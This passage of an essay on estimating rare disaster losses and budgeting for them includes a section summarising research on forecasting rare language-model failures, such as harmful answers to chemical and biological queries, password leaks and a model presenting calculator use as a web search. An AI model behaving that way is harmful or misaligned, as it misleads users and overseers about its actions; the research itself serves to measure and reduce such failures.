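| Epidemics, by deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 72 epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | Above about 200,000 deaths | 0.62 |
| Wars between states (Clauset) | 95 wars, 1823–2003 | 7,061 or more battle deaths (51 wars) | 0.53 |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and colleagues) | 9,101 deadly attacks, 1968–2006 | 12 or more deaths (547 attacks) | 1.38 |

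The distribution of deaths per terrorist attack has a heavy tail but a finite average. By the share formula, the largest 1% of attacks with at least 12 deaths cause about 28% of the deaths in that group. The formula does not apply to epidemics and wars because their α is below 1, which makes the fitted average infinite.

The true average must be finite, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set the upper limit on deaths at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020. When α is below 1, the average depends heavily on this limit. With an α of 0.62, raising the limit tenfold multiplies the average by about 2.4. The 72 recorded epidemics killed an average of 4.9 million people each, with the Black Death accounting for almost two-fifths of the total. When Cirillo and Taleb include possible epidemics larger than any on record, the average rises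 to 7 million.

Their estimate of α is very uncertain. The range within two standard errors is about 0.4 to 1.7, so the average may be finite even without a limit. Corral replied in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) by fitting a log-normal distribution to the same data. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, and the average is always finite. The log-normal fitted the full list better than a power law, which was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics. Data that Corral simulated from the log-normal curve also showed the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average.

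Corral's objection is sound, but it doesn't show that epidemics are less dangerous. His fitted curve implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or about 14 million if no epidemic can kill more than 7.7 billion people, compared with the recorded average of 4.9 million. The two sides disagree about the shape of the curve, but the historical average is probably too low under either shape.

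The date when a record of wars begins can decide whether wars between states or civil wars look worse. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) give figures for 38 wars between states since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of 20,858. That makes about 3.5 million battle deaths in the wars between states and 4.0 million in the civil wars, so on this record the smaller, more frequent wars did slightly more harm. But the Second World War alone killed 16.6 million in battle, more than twice as many as all these later wars combined.

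Very large civil wars tend to become less intense from year to year, while large wars between states can keep escalating. This difference may explain why civil wars have fewer extremes.

Two centuries of data on wars are not enough to show whether the risk of a large war has changed. A large war, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every six years between 1823 and 1939 and about every thirteen years between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them had a period at least as peaceful as the years after 1940. He estimates that the peace would have to last about another hundred years before we could distinguish it from luck. Efforts to prevent war may well have worked, but a funder can't tell from the number of large wars.

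The results also depend on how severity is measured. Newman ranks wars by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. By that measure, the worst war from 1816 to 1980 was between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, at 382, compared with 106 for the Second World War. The fitted α for this measure is 0.8.

### Earthquakes

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports power-law tails with similar exponents for deaths in wars and in natural disasters. However, researchers disagree about the exponent for earthquake damage.

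*Earthquake Size Distribution and Earthquake Insurance* (Kagan, 1997) estimates an α below 1 for losses in large earthquakes, in which case the few largest ones mostly determine the average. *Trends in global earthquake loss* (Arnst, Wenzel and Daniell, 2016) uses damage data from 1900 to 2015 and finds an α of about 1.7 for losses below $10 billion. If that held at every size, the largest 1% of earthquakes would cause only 15% of the damage. But the second paper fits a separate curve to losses above $10 billion, so the 1.7 doesn't apply to the events that matter most in Kagan's estimate. An insurer who used it for the largest earthquakes could set aside far too little.

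It would also be a mistake to extend a power law to unlimited sizes. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) describes the objection that earthquakes would then release infinite energy in the long run. Kagan therefore cuts the curve off at a maximum size or makes it fall faster near the end. The few largest earthquakes on record can't fix this limit precisely, so it comes from physics.

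### Intensive and extensive risk

The United Nations distinguishes two kinds of disaster risk. *Intensive risk* comes from severe events that are rare or moderately frequent, such as major earthquakes and tsunamis. *Extensive risk* comes from small, frequent events, such as local floods, storms and fires. *Intensive and extensive risk*, a page on the UN's disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, gives the cut-offs used for a 2015 assessment of 85 countries and two Indian states. A disaster counted as extensive if it killed fewer than 30 people or destroyed fewer than 600 houses. The page describes any such threshold as arbitrary.

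According to PreventionWeb, small, frequent disasters, which it calls "extensive", cause 14% of deaths. They also cause at least 42% of economic losses in low- and middle-income countries. In an analysis of 65 countries and states, small events caused more than 90% of interruptions to power and water supplies. A government that counted only deaths would put most of its effort into large disasters, but it would divide that effort much more evenly if it counted economic losses instead.

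The 14% is uncertain because it depends on which large disasters happened during the period. If a few more had doubled the deaths from intensive disasters, the share from extensive disasters would have been about 7.5%.

Some hazards do most of their harm in frequent events. PreventionWeb describes an analysis of floods from 1976 to 2016 in the 30 countries with the most flood deaths. The smaller floods killed an average of 40 people each and the larger ones 6,200, yet the smaller ones caused about 70% of all flood deaths. For that to be true, there must have been roughly 360 small floods for every large one. (The average of 40 is above the cut-off of 30 deaths, so this analysis must have drawn the line somewhere else.)

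Lightning is a clearer case, because a single strike seldom kills many people, but many deaths are missing from the records. PreventionWeb lists 8,862 lightning deaths in India from 1970 to 2019, but 1,333 in just four months of 2019. Four months are unlikely to have had 15% of the deaths of fifty years, so officials probably failed to record many earlier ones. Undercounting makes frequent hazards look smaller than they are, just as a short record does for rare ones.

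According to PreventionWeb, it is usually cheaper for a government to reduce its frequent losses and insure against the rare ones, up to a limit. This is sensible financial advice, but insurance pays for rebuilding and doesn't save lives. Since most deaths occur in rare, severe disasters, a government that considered only the cost of damage would neglect them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) compares the apparently infinite risk of epidemics and wars with Weitzman's dismal theorem. But Weitzman showed in 2009 that the infinity in his theorem can arise from ordinary data, without a list of disasters, when nobody knows how widely outcomes vary.

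His argument starts with someone forecasting future consumption from a limited number of observations. Suppose the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with a known average and an unknown spread, and the spread estimated from ten observations is one unit. If the spread were known to be exactly one unit, the chance of a result ten units below the average would be about one in 10²³.

But the true spread could be larger than ten observations suggest. If we average the forecast over every possible spread, weighting each by how well it fits the data, the tail becomes much heavier. The chance of a result ten units below average is now roughly one in a million. Far from the centre, doubling the size of a fall divides its probability by about a thousand, whereas on the bell curve that factor would keep growing as the falls got larger.

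The last step weighs each outcome by the welfare lost. With the welfare function −1/C, every halving of consumption doubles the loss. The heavy-tailed probability drops quickly at first, but after about fifteen halvings, each further halving of consumption reduces the probability by less than half. Each one therefore adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the sum has no limit. Under these assumptions, society should give up almost anything today to secure a little consumption in the worst future.

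More observations would thin the tail and delay the point at which the sum starts to grow, but no finite number of them would prevent that growth.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the forecast has a heavy enough tail and the welfare loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that the second condition is implausible because it implies that society would spend almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of a deadly asteroid. People also learn as the climate changes and can cut emissions more sharply if the news is bad, while the theorem treats the future as a single random draw.

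The economist Antony Millner focused on the welfare function. Economists chose functions like −1/C to describe choices at ordinary levels of consumption (C), and have no evidence that these functions apply when consumption is near zero. If the welfare loss has a limit, the expected loss is finite no matter how heavy the tail is.

These replies are convincing against an infinite expected loss. Fifteen halvings would leave people with less than a thirty-thousandth of today's consumption, so the infinity comes entirely from conditions in which nobody could survive. Weitzman used a lower bound on consumption to make the expected loss finite. His more lasting point is that the answer then depends on the bound, which past data can't determine. A planner should therefore repeat the calculation with several limits on the worst loss. If the decision changes with the limit, the limit deserves more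 attention than the average loss.

### What past losses leave out

Records of past losses reflect the people and buildings that were exposed at the time. Holzer and Savage (2013), in *Global earthquake fatalities and population*, find that the number of earthquakes killing more than 100,000 people rises with world population. There were four in the twentieth century, and they predict about nine, give or take three, in the twenty-first if the population reaches 10.1 billion. A planner who used the twentieth-century rate would expect only four.

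Cooke and Nieboer show that when α is below 1, the average loss tends to rise as a record lengthens even if nothing has changed, so rising losses don't always mean rising exposure. *Damage from natural disasters* (Rodkin and Pisarenko, 2008) describes rapid growth in average disaster damage, which people have usually blamed on larger populations, hazardous industry and a deteriorating environment. Cooke and Nieboer suggest shuffling the years into random order to see whether the apparent trend remains.

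Protection can also change exposure. In an example from PreventionWeb, defences against a flood expected once in 20 years may encourage people to build on the floodplain. Small floods then stop appearing in the loss record, while a 1-in-200-year flood causes more damage.

The rate of new epidemic outbreaks has varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was likely to occur once every 91 years at the time and once every 400 years today. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades, the interval would fall to 127 years. They also left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so their fit describes how diseases spread without modern medicine.

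Some hazards have no record. A newly built dam has no history, and no war has involved a large nuclear exchange. Clauset's curve can be extended to a war that kills a billion people, but nothing in the battles since 1823 shows that such a war would follow the same curve. As with the county's dam, an estimate has to come from models, partial failures and judgement, because years without an event can at best set an upper limit on how often it happens.

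The worst losses would leave nobody to record them. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 10% chance of extinction per century, and another 1,000 each had a 0.01% chance, about 122 of the first group and 998 of the second would still have people after twenty centuries. The records on every surviving planet would show no extinction, whichever group it belonged to. Most survivors would live on the safer planets, but philosophers disagree about how much reassurance anyone should take from having survived.

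Astronomers can estimate how often large objects strike by studying craters on the Moon, which remain whether or not anyone on Earth would have survived similar impacts. Newman finds that the craters' sizes roughly follow a power law. There is no similar record for engineered diseases or nuclear war.

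## When to measure before spending

Past records don't contain the probability of an engineered pandemic or of the collapse of a newly built dam, but the best way to divide a budget can depend on that probability. A funder can allocate the money based on a guess or pay for research first. If a study could determine the probability for a small part of the budget, it may save more lives than any other use of that money.

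### What a measurement is worth

The *value of information* is how much a measurement can be expected to improve the best available decision. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A saves 8 lives a year. Programme B halves the chance of an event that would kill 20,000 people. Without B, the yearly probability of that event is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the funder considers the two equally likely. B therefore saves an expected 10 or 0.1 lives a year, an average of 5.05, so without more information the funder should choose A.

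Suppose the funder could learn the true probability first. Half the time it would be 1 in 1,000, and the funder would choose B and save 10 lives a year. The other half, the funder would stay with A and save 8. The average is 9, so perfect information is worth one life a year. If the chosen programme runs for twenty years, the information is worth 20 lives, more than the 16 that A would save in two years.

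All of the gain comes from cases in which the funder switches to B. Real studies are sometimes wrong, and B is the better choice only if the higher probability is at least 80% likely to be correct. The table shows what a study is worth if it is equally accurate whichever probability is true.

| Accuracy of the study | Lives B is expected to save a year if the study finds the higher probability | Value of the study (lives a year) |
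|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 9.01 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 8.02 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 7.53 | 0 |

A study that is right three times in four is worthless here because the funder would choose A whatever the result.

Information can also be worth little when the funder can split the money. In the earlier example with a $10 million budget, suppose the rare event's annual probability is equally likely to be 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000. The rare hazard should get $6.7 million in the first case and $2.0 million in the second. A funder who doesn't know which is true would do best to give it $5.1 million, leaving an average of 11.3 deaths a year. Knowing the probability would reduce that average to 10.8, saving only half a life a year even though the best allocation is more than three times as large in one case as in the other.

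### Waiting for an accident

The cheapest way to estimate the probability of an event is to wait and count, but this reveals little about rare disasters. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year has a 99% chance of not happening in ten years. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance is 99.99%. If an analyst initially considers the two probabilities equally likely, ten years without the event lowers the chance that the higher one is correct only from 50% to 49.75%.

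Ten years without the event can't change the decision, because they only make A look slightly better. The funder would switch to B only if the event happened, which would kill 20,000 people and has about a 0.5% chance of happening in ten years. Waiting that long would therefore help later decisions save only about 0.01 more lives a year on average.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to set an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred during a period of observation. If an event has a yearly probability p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n years without an event, an analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n a year. Ten years without an event rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without an event,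 and ruling out 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000.

Watching 300 similar sites for ten years also gives 3,000 years of experience. But this works only if the sites are alike, because one badly built dam among 300 sound ones would hardly affect the total.

### Proving reliability by testing

Engineers can run a machine or a program many times before anyone depends on it, which gathers experience faster than waiting does, but such testing can't verify the strictest requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that their earlier work began with requirements for some safety-critical systems to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ an hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running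 day and night would need 340 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that ultrahigh dependability requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A program may be that reliable even if no feasible test would show it.

A test without failures proves little about long-term reliability. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of completing another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of completing another billion. Tests also have to resemble real use, and when engineers change a program to fix a fault, it is, strictly speaking, a new program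 with no record.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

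Even modest reliability can be worth measuring. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. If a requirement is one failure in 1,000 uses, 3,000 realistic tests without a failure are enough, and a failure on the twentieth test would be very useful to know about.

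### Measuring part of the path

A rare disaster often needs several things to go wrong together, and each of them may be common enough to measure. A *precursor* is a near miss or partial failure in which some of these things go wrong. Suppose the event in programme B happens only when a warning system fails and the last barrier then fails too, and the barrier fails in one of every hundred warning-system failures. The warning system then fails about once in ten years if the event's probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, and about once in a thousand years if it is 1 in 100,000.

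Ten years without a warning failure would now lower the chance that the higher probability is correct from 50% to 27%. One or more failures would raise it to 98%, and the funder should switch to B. Counting warning failures for ten years is worth about 0.6 lives a year, some sixty times as much as waiting for the disaster itself. However, this calculation depends on the assumed failure rate of the last barrier. If that barrier fails one time in ten rather than one in a hundred, the same number of warning failures means ten times the risk.

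Tewari and Paiva use near misses to estimate industrial risks when there are few actual injuries to study. They score the severity of each incident twice, for the harm it did and for the worst harm it could have done. A wrench that falls beside a worker would score zero for actual harm but might score four, meaning death, for potential harm. Their model combines these scores with routine observations of safe and unsafe behaviour. It uses far more evidence than an injury count does, but someone still has to judge what the worst outcome could have been.

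A *fault tree* is a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause an accident. Engineers test the components and combine their failure rates. Suppose a chemical tank bursts only if its cooling fails, which happens once in 100 years, and both of its relief valves stick. About 300 successful tests of each valve would show that it sticks less than 1% of the time. If each valve sticks exactly 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the tank bursts with a probability of

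0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million a year.

Confirming this by watching the tank would take 3 million years. But suppose a tenth of valve failures have a shared cause, such as a bad batch of springs, that makes both valves stick. The chance that both stick is then 0.001 + 0.009², and the tank bursts about eleven times as often as it would if the valves failed independently. Testing one valve at a time would never reveal this. The problem is worse for software, because two programs written by separate teams may fail on the same inputs, and proving that they almost never do takes about as much testing as testing the whole system.

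When engineers have a good computer model, they can estimate the probability of a rare disaster with *rare-event simulation*. They might simulate 1,000 storms over a reservoir and keep the 100 that raise the water highest. They then make small random changes to those storms, discarding any new storm that raises the water less than the weakest of the 100, until they have 1,000 again. The new set represents the worst tenth of storms. After five rounds, it represents the worst 1 in 100,000. If 200 of those 1,000 storms overflow the dam, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or 2 in a million per storm.

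This takes about 6,000 simulated storms. With the same number of ordinary random storms, the chance of seeing even one overflow would be about 1%. The method saves computing time, but it can't correct a model that gets the rainfall wrong.

### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

Companies that release language models, the systems behind chatbots, can run far more tests than a dam owner. They still face the same problem, because they may test a model on thousands of messages and then release it to users who send billions.

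In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst failures in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing has gone wrong. A model's answers vary at random, so each query has some chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They estimate this probability for every test query, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend in those values to larger numbers of queries.

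The trend is a straight line if you plot the score −log(−log p) for each probability p against the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst in 100,000 has a chance of about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400.

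Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

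The researchers also used the forecasts to decide how to use a fixed computing budget. They chose between a model that needs little computing and one that needs more to write queries meant to provoke failures. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. They were right 79% of the time when the choice mattered most, changing the result more than a hundredfold.

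Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and later queries were of the same kind. A direct follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), tested their method on real messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low, though the extrapolation was only eightfold.

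A small test can miss a whole type of message. In one experiment, 0.32% of messages were specially designed attacks. A test of 44 messages has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. If the test contains none, evaluators cannot predict the attacks from the trend among ordinary messages, just as engineers cannot predict a dam failure from a record of small floods.

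Schwarzer and Niekum retrained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a navigation game. But when they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate rare failures more directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomly sampled wording, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

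To avoid so much sampling, they alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. Fifty such answers in 500 samples would imply a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the original. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, rewording one request raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from another.

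Newer methods extend the range of what can be estimated, but not always under realistic conditions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts the stepwise method from the storm example to probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, in small models. It finds that some existing estimators return zero for the rarest events and another tends to overestimate them. Which estimator is best depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internal workings, but it uses artificially generated messages and cautions that its probabilities are not estimates of what happens in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues,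 2026) keeps the original model and repeatedly shifts the sampling toward partly written answers that look likelier to end in failure.

The best check of pre-release forecasts of misbehaviour against real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations with an earlier model. They counted 20 types of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

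On average, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was more useful when rates had changed, and did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. But it is little help in measuring the rarest failures. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and by the rule of three, seeing none would only show that the rate was below 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

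### Objections to measuring first

Measurement works best on frequent harms, so a funder who insists on it may fund only those. Suppose the funder is already 90% sure that the higher probability for programme B is correct. B is then expected to save 9 lives a year, and A is expected to save 8. A funder who supports only programmes with measured results would still choose A, and could expect to save one fewer life a year. Managers can make a similar mistake when they take a low injury rate as evidence that an explosion is unlikely.

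This objection applies to treating unmeasured benefits as zero. A value-of-information calculation counts them at their expected size, and often favours studying the rare hazard because so little is known about it. But the objection still matters in practice, since a budget committee may find it easier to defend spending that measurably saves 8 lives than spending that is expected to save 9 but whose effect can't be measured.

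Delay can also be a bigger loss than the price of the study. If the funder holds the money for a year while waiting for perfect information, 8 people die whom programme A would have saved. The information is worth one life a year, so it takes eight years of better decisions to make up for the wait. If the funder runs A during the study, waiting loses no lives compared with choosing A outright. It is therefore usually best to fund the programme that looks best now and study the other one at the same time, provided the funder can still switch later, which it can't do with money already spent on concrete.

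Some events, such as an extinction, allow no second try, so the funder has to act on precursors and models. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing severe failures during an evaluation may also do harm, so they prefer extrapolation. Williams and colleagues want to forecast the damage from AI models that can edit files and send network requests. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause that damage, so they have another model imitate the systems' responses.

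### When to stop measuring

A funder should pay for another measurement only if some possible result would change how the money is divided and the expected improvement is worth the cost and delay. Before commissioning a study, the funder can list the results it might produce, decide how to divide the money after each, and skip the study if the division is always the same.

Suppose studies of programme B are each 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. The first study is worth 0.51 lives a year. If it finds the lower probability, the chance that the higher one is correct falls to 10%. A second study that disagreed would only bring that chance back to 50%, and the funder would still choose A, so the second study is worth nothing on its own.

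If the first study finds the higher probability, the funder switches to B, but a second study could reverse that decision. It has an 18% chance of finding the lower probability, which would return the chance that the higher one is correct to 50% and make A better by 2.95 lives a year. The second study is therefore worth 0.53 lives a year, slightly more than the first. If it also finds the higher probability, the chance that this is correct rises to 99%, and no single further study could change the choice. Two more could, but together they would be worth less than a tenth of a life a year.

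A study's value also depends on how long its result will be used. A study worth 0.53 lives a year is worth about 10 lives if the programme will run for twenty years, but only about one if the funder must decide again in two. The second study is worth this much only if it can be wrong for different reasons than the first. If both teams rely on the same untested flood model, their agreement adds almost no information, and the money would be better spent on testing the model.

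## How people weigh disasters and divide budgets in surveys and experiments

Some researchers have asked people to choose between outcomes such as ten deaths in one event and ten deaths in ten events. The county couldn't settle which is worse by measuring the dam and the junctions more accurately. Other researchers have given people a budget, a goal and all the probabilities, then compared their spending with the best possible division. Those spending decisions can be wrong in a way that a preference about how deaths are grouped can't, though such a preference can be inconsistent.

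### Choices between lives

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. They use the term *catastrophe acceptance* for the opposite of catastrophe aversion, a preference for the more spread-out of two risks with the same expected toll. Thirteen of the results show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. (Three studies appear twice in the list, so there are fewer independent results than 19.)

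*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) is the best-known study and one of the mixed ones. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One version described the programmes' results in lives saved, and the other in deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
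|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

The two versions describe the same programmes. The certain one leaves 400 people dead, and the gamble leaves 400 dead on average, but the actual toll could be higher or lower. The wording moved the result by 50 percentage points, although anyone with a settled attitude to large death tolls would answer both versions the same way. Dozens of later studies have found the same pattern. When the political scientist James Druckman stated both the deaths and the lives saved for each programme, 57% chose the gamble, a much smaller majority than when he mentioned only deaths.

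A regulator could therefore get public support for either policy by choosing what to count. The effect of wording also weakens some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance, because people tend to favour gambles when the choices are described in terms of deaths. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff thought this description the most natural, and at least 70% of his participants took the gamble in every version, with tolls from 100 to 100,000. Another pair of researchers changed people's answers to the disease problem just by showing them different patterns of death tolls beforehand.

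### One certain death or a shared risk

Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that sharing independent risks more equally widens the spread of possible death tolls. In 1982 Hammerton and colleagues replied with a short experimental note of the same title. They asked 118 people whether society should accept the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1-in-100 risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Of the 118, 100 approved of the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse choice.

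Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the question in *Equity in Social Risk* and got nearly the opposite result, with 42 of their 53 participants preferring the shared risk. Both samples were small. Neither experiment involved much of a catastrophe. Under the shared risk, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people die, but only about one chance in 300 that five or more die.

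Keller and Sarin also asked their participants to imagine being a health officer for 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. Without treatment, each islander has a 15% chance of dying. The officer has 3,000 milligrams of serum and can either give everyone 30 milligrams, which lowers each person's risk to 10%, or give 60 to each of the 50 northerners, which lowers their risk to 5% but leaves the 50 southerners at 15%. Ten deaths are expected either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose to treat everyone.

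Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal treatment has the wider spread of possible deaths. But the spreads are almost the same, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths if everyone gets serum and 2.96 if only the northerners do. Such a small difference is unlikely to be why 52 people chose equal treatment. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. This is good evidence that people want to share risk equally, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how they feel about large death tolls.

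### Railways, roads and reactors

Some researchers have asked more directly about how deaths are grouped. In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people to compare 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate ones were. When they had to choose which kind of accident to spend a safety budget on, 23% chose large accidents. Slovic and colleagues had found something similar in 1984 among several hundred students. More than 70% preferred to reduce the frequency of single-death accidents rather than 300-death accidents, even though reducing the frequency of the larger accidents would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%.

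These answers may reflect judgments about blame and future accidents as well as how bad the deaths are. Participants in one of Rheinberger's studies said that a planner should be held accountable for many small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random. Someone who hears of 25 separate accidents on a railway may conclude that its managers are careless and that more accidents will follow. A researcher could easily mistake that prediction for a preference about how deaths are grouped.

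Rheinberger also estimated a weight for large accidents from people's choices between road-safety policies. He assumed that the harm of an accident with *d* deaths is *d* raised to some power, so a power above 1 means catastrophe aversion and a power below 1 means catastrophe acceptance. His estimate was 0.84. At that power, one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as about 48 accidents with one death each. Under the Dutch line for industrial sites, it is as bad as 10,000 of them. The county's junctions and dam each cause one expected death a year. A power of 0.84 reduces the harm from the junctions to 0.98 and the harm from the dam to 0.45.

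The county shouldn't use this figure for its dam, because it comes from choices about roads that kill between one and six people a year, and the dam could kill 1,000 at once. Rheinberger and Treich also suggest that people may give large tolls too little weight because they can't take them in emotionally, which psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. If so, a county that adopted the public's weight would let this emotional limit shape its budget.

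The kind of hazard matters too. A study of nuclear power by Itaoka and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion. People paid attention to how many an accident would kill, but not to how likely it was. Rheinberger and Treich point out that people dread nuclear accidents and have little control over them, but feel they have considerable control on the road. The nuclear study also involved far more deaths, between 4,000 and 20,000, so it can't show whether dread or the size of the toll caused this aversion.

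Officials don't always agree with the public. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public preferred preventing frequent accidents with one death each. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred this, about 40% preferred preventing large accidents, and the rest had no preference. Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators what chance of 100 deaths, and what chance of 1,000, would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of 10 deaths. An official who cared only about expected deaths would answer one in 100 and one in 1,000. The administrators' answers showed strong catastrophe aversion, but these officials were responsible for local safety, so they may also have been thinking of the constraints of their own jobs.

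Nearly all these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Participants usually considered a problem on its own and ignored what their choice would cost. Researchers can use real stakes if they replace deaths with money, but the results may not apply to deaths. In one such experiment, people were willing to pay more to insure against a loss that was independent of other people's losses than against one that would hit everyone at once, which suggests that they would rather lose money when others do too.

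So the surveys give good reason to doubt the claim that the public demands a steep limit on large accidents. The limit might still be right, but its defenders would need another argument, such as the harm a disaster does to hospitals and governments.

### What Americans want their government to prevent

People who choose between invented programmes have no reason to use what they know about real hazards. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 real hazards, from cancer to nuclear war. These included all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with rarer ones. Respondents compared two randomly chosen hazards at a time and judged, for example, which had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, or which the federal government should spend more to reduce. A hazard's score on each question was the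 share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

Respondents knew roughly which hazards kill more people. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with actual deaths, and they got 72% of the comparisons right. But they didn't rely much on this knowledge when they set priorities. Perceived harm alone explained about a third of the variation in spending priorities, while perceived unfairness and government responsibility together explained 83%. With the other measures held constant, a hazard that scored 10 percentage points higher on unfairness scored about 4 points higher on priority, compared with 3.4 points for government responsibility and 1.1 for harm.

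For example, respondents ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, about level with bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third for spending. They also ranked it second for unfairness, behind child abuse, and second for government responsibility, behind nuclear war. Cancer and heart disease were the top two priorities, so people did not ignore large everyday harms.

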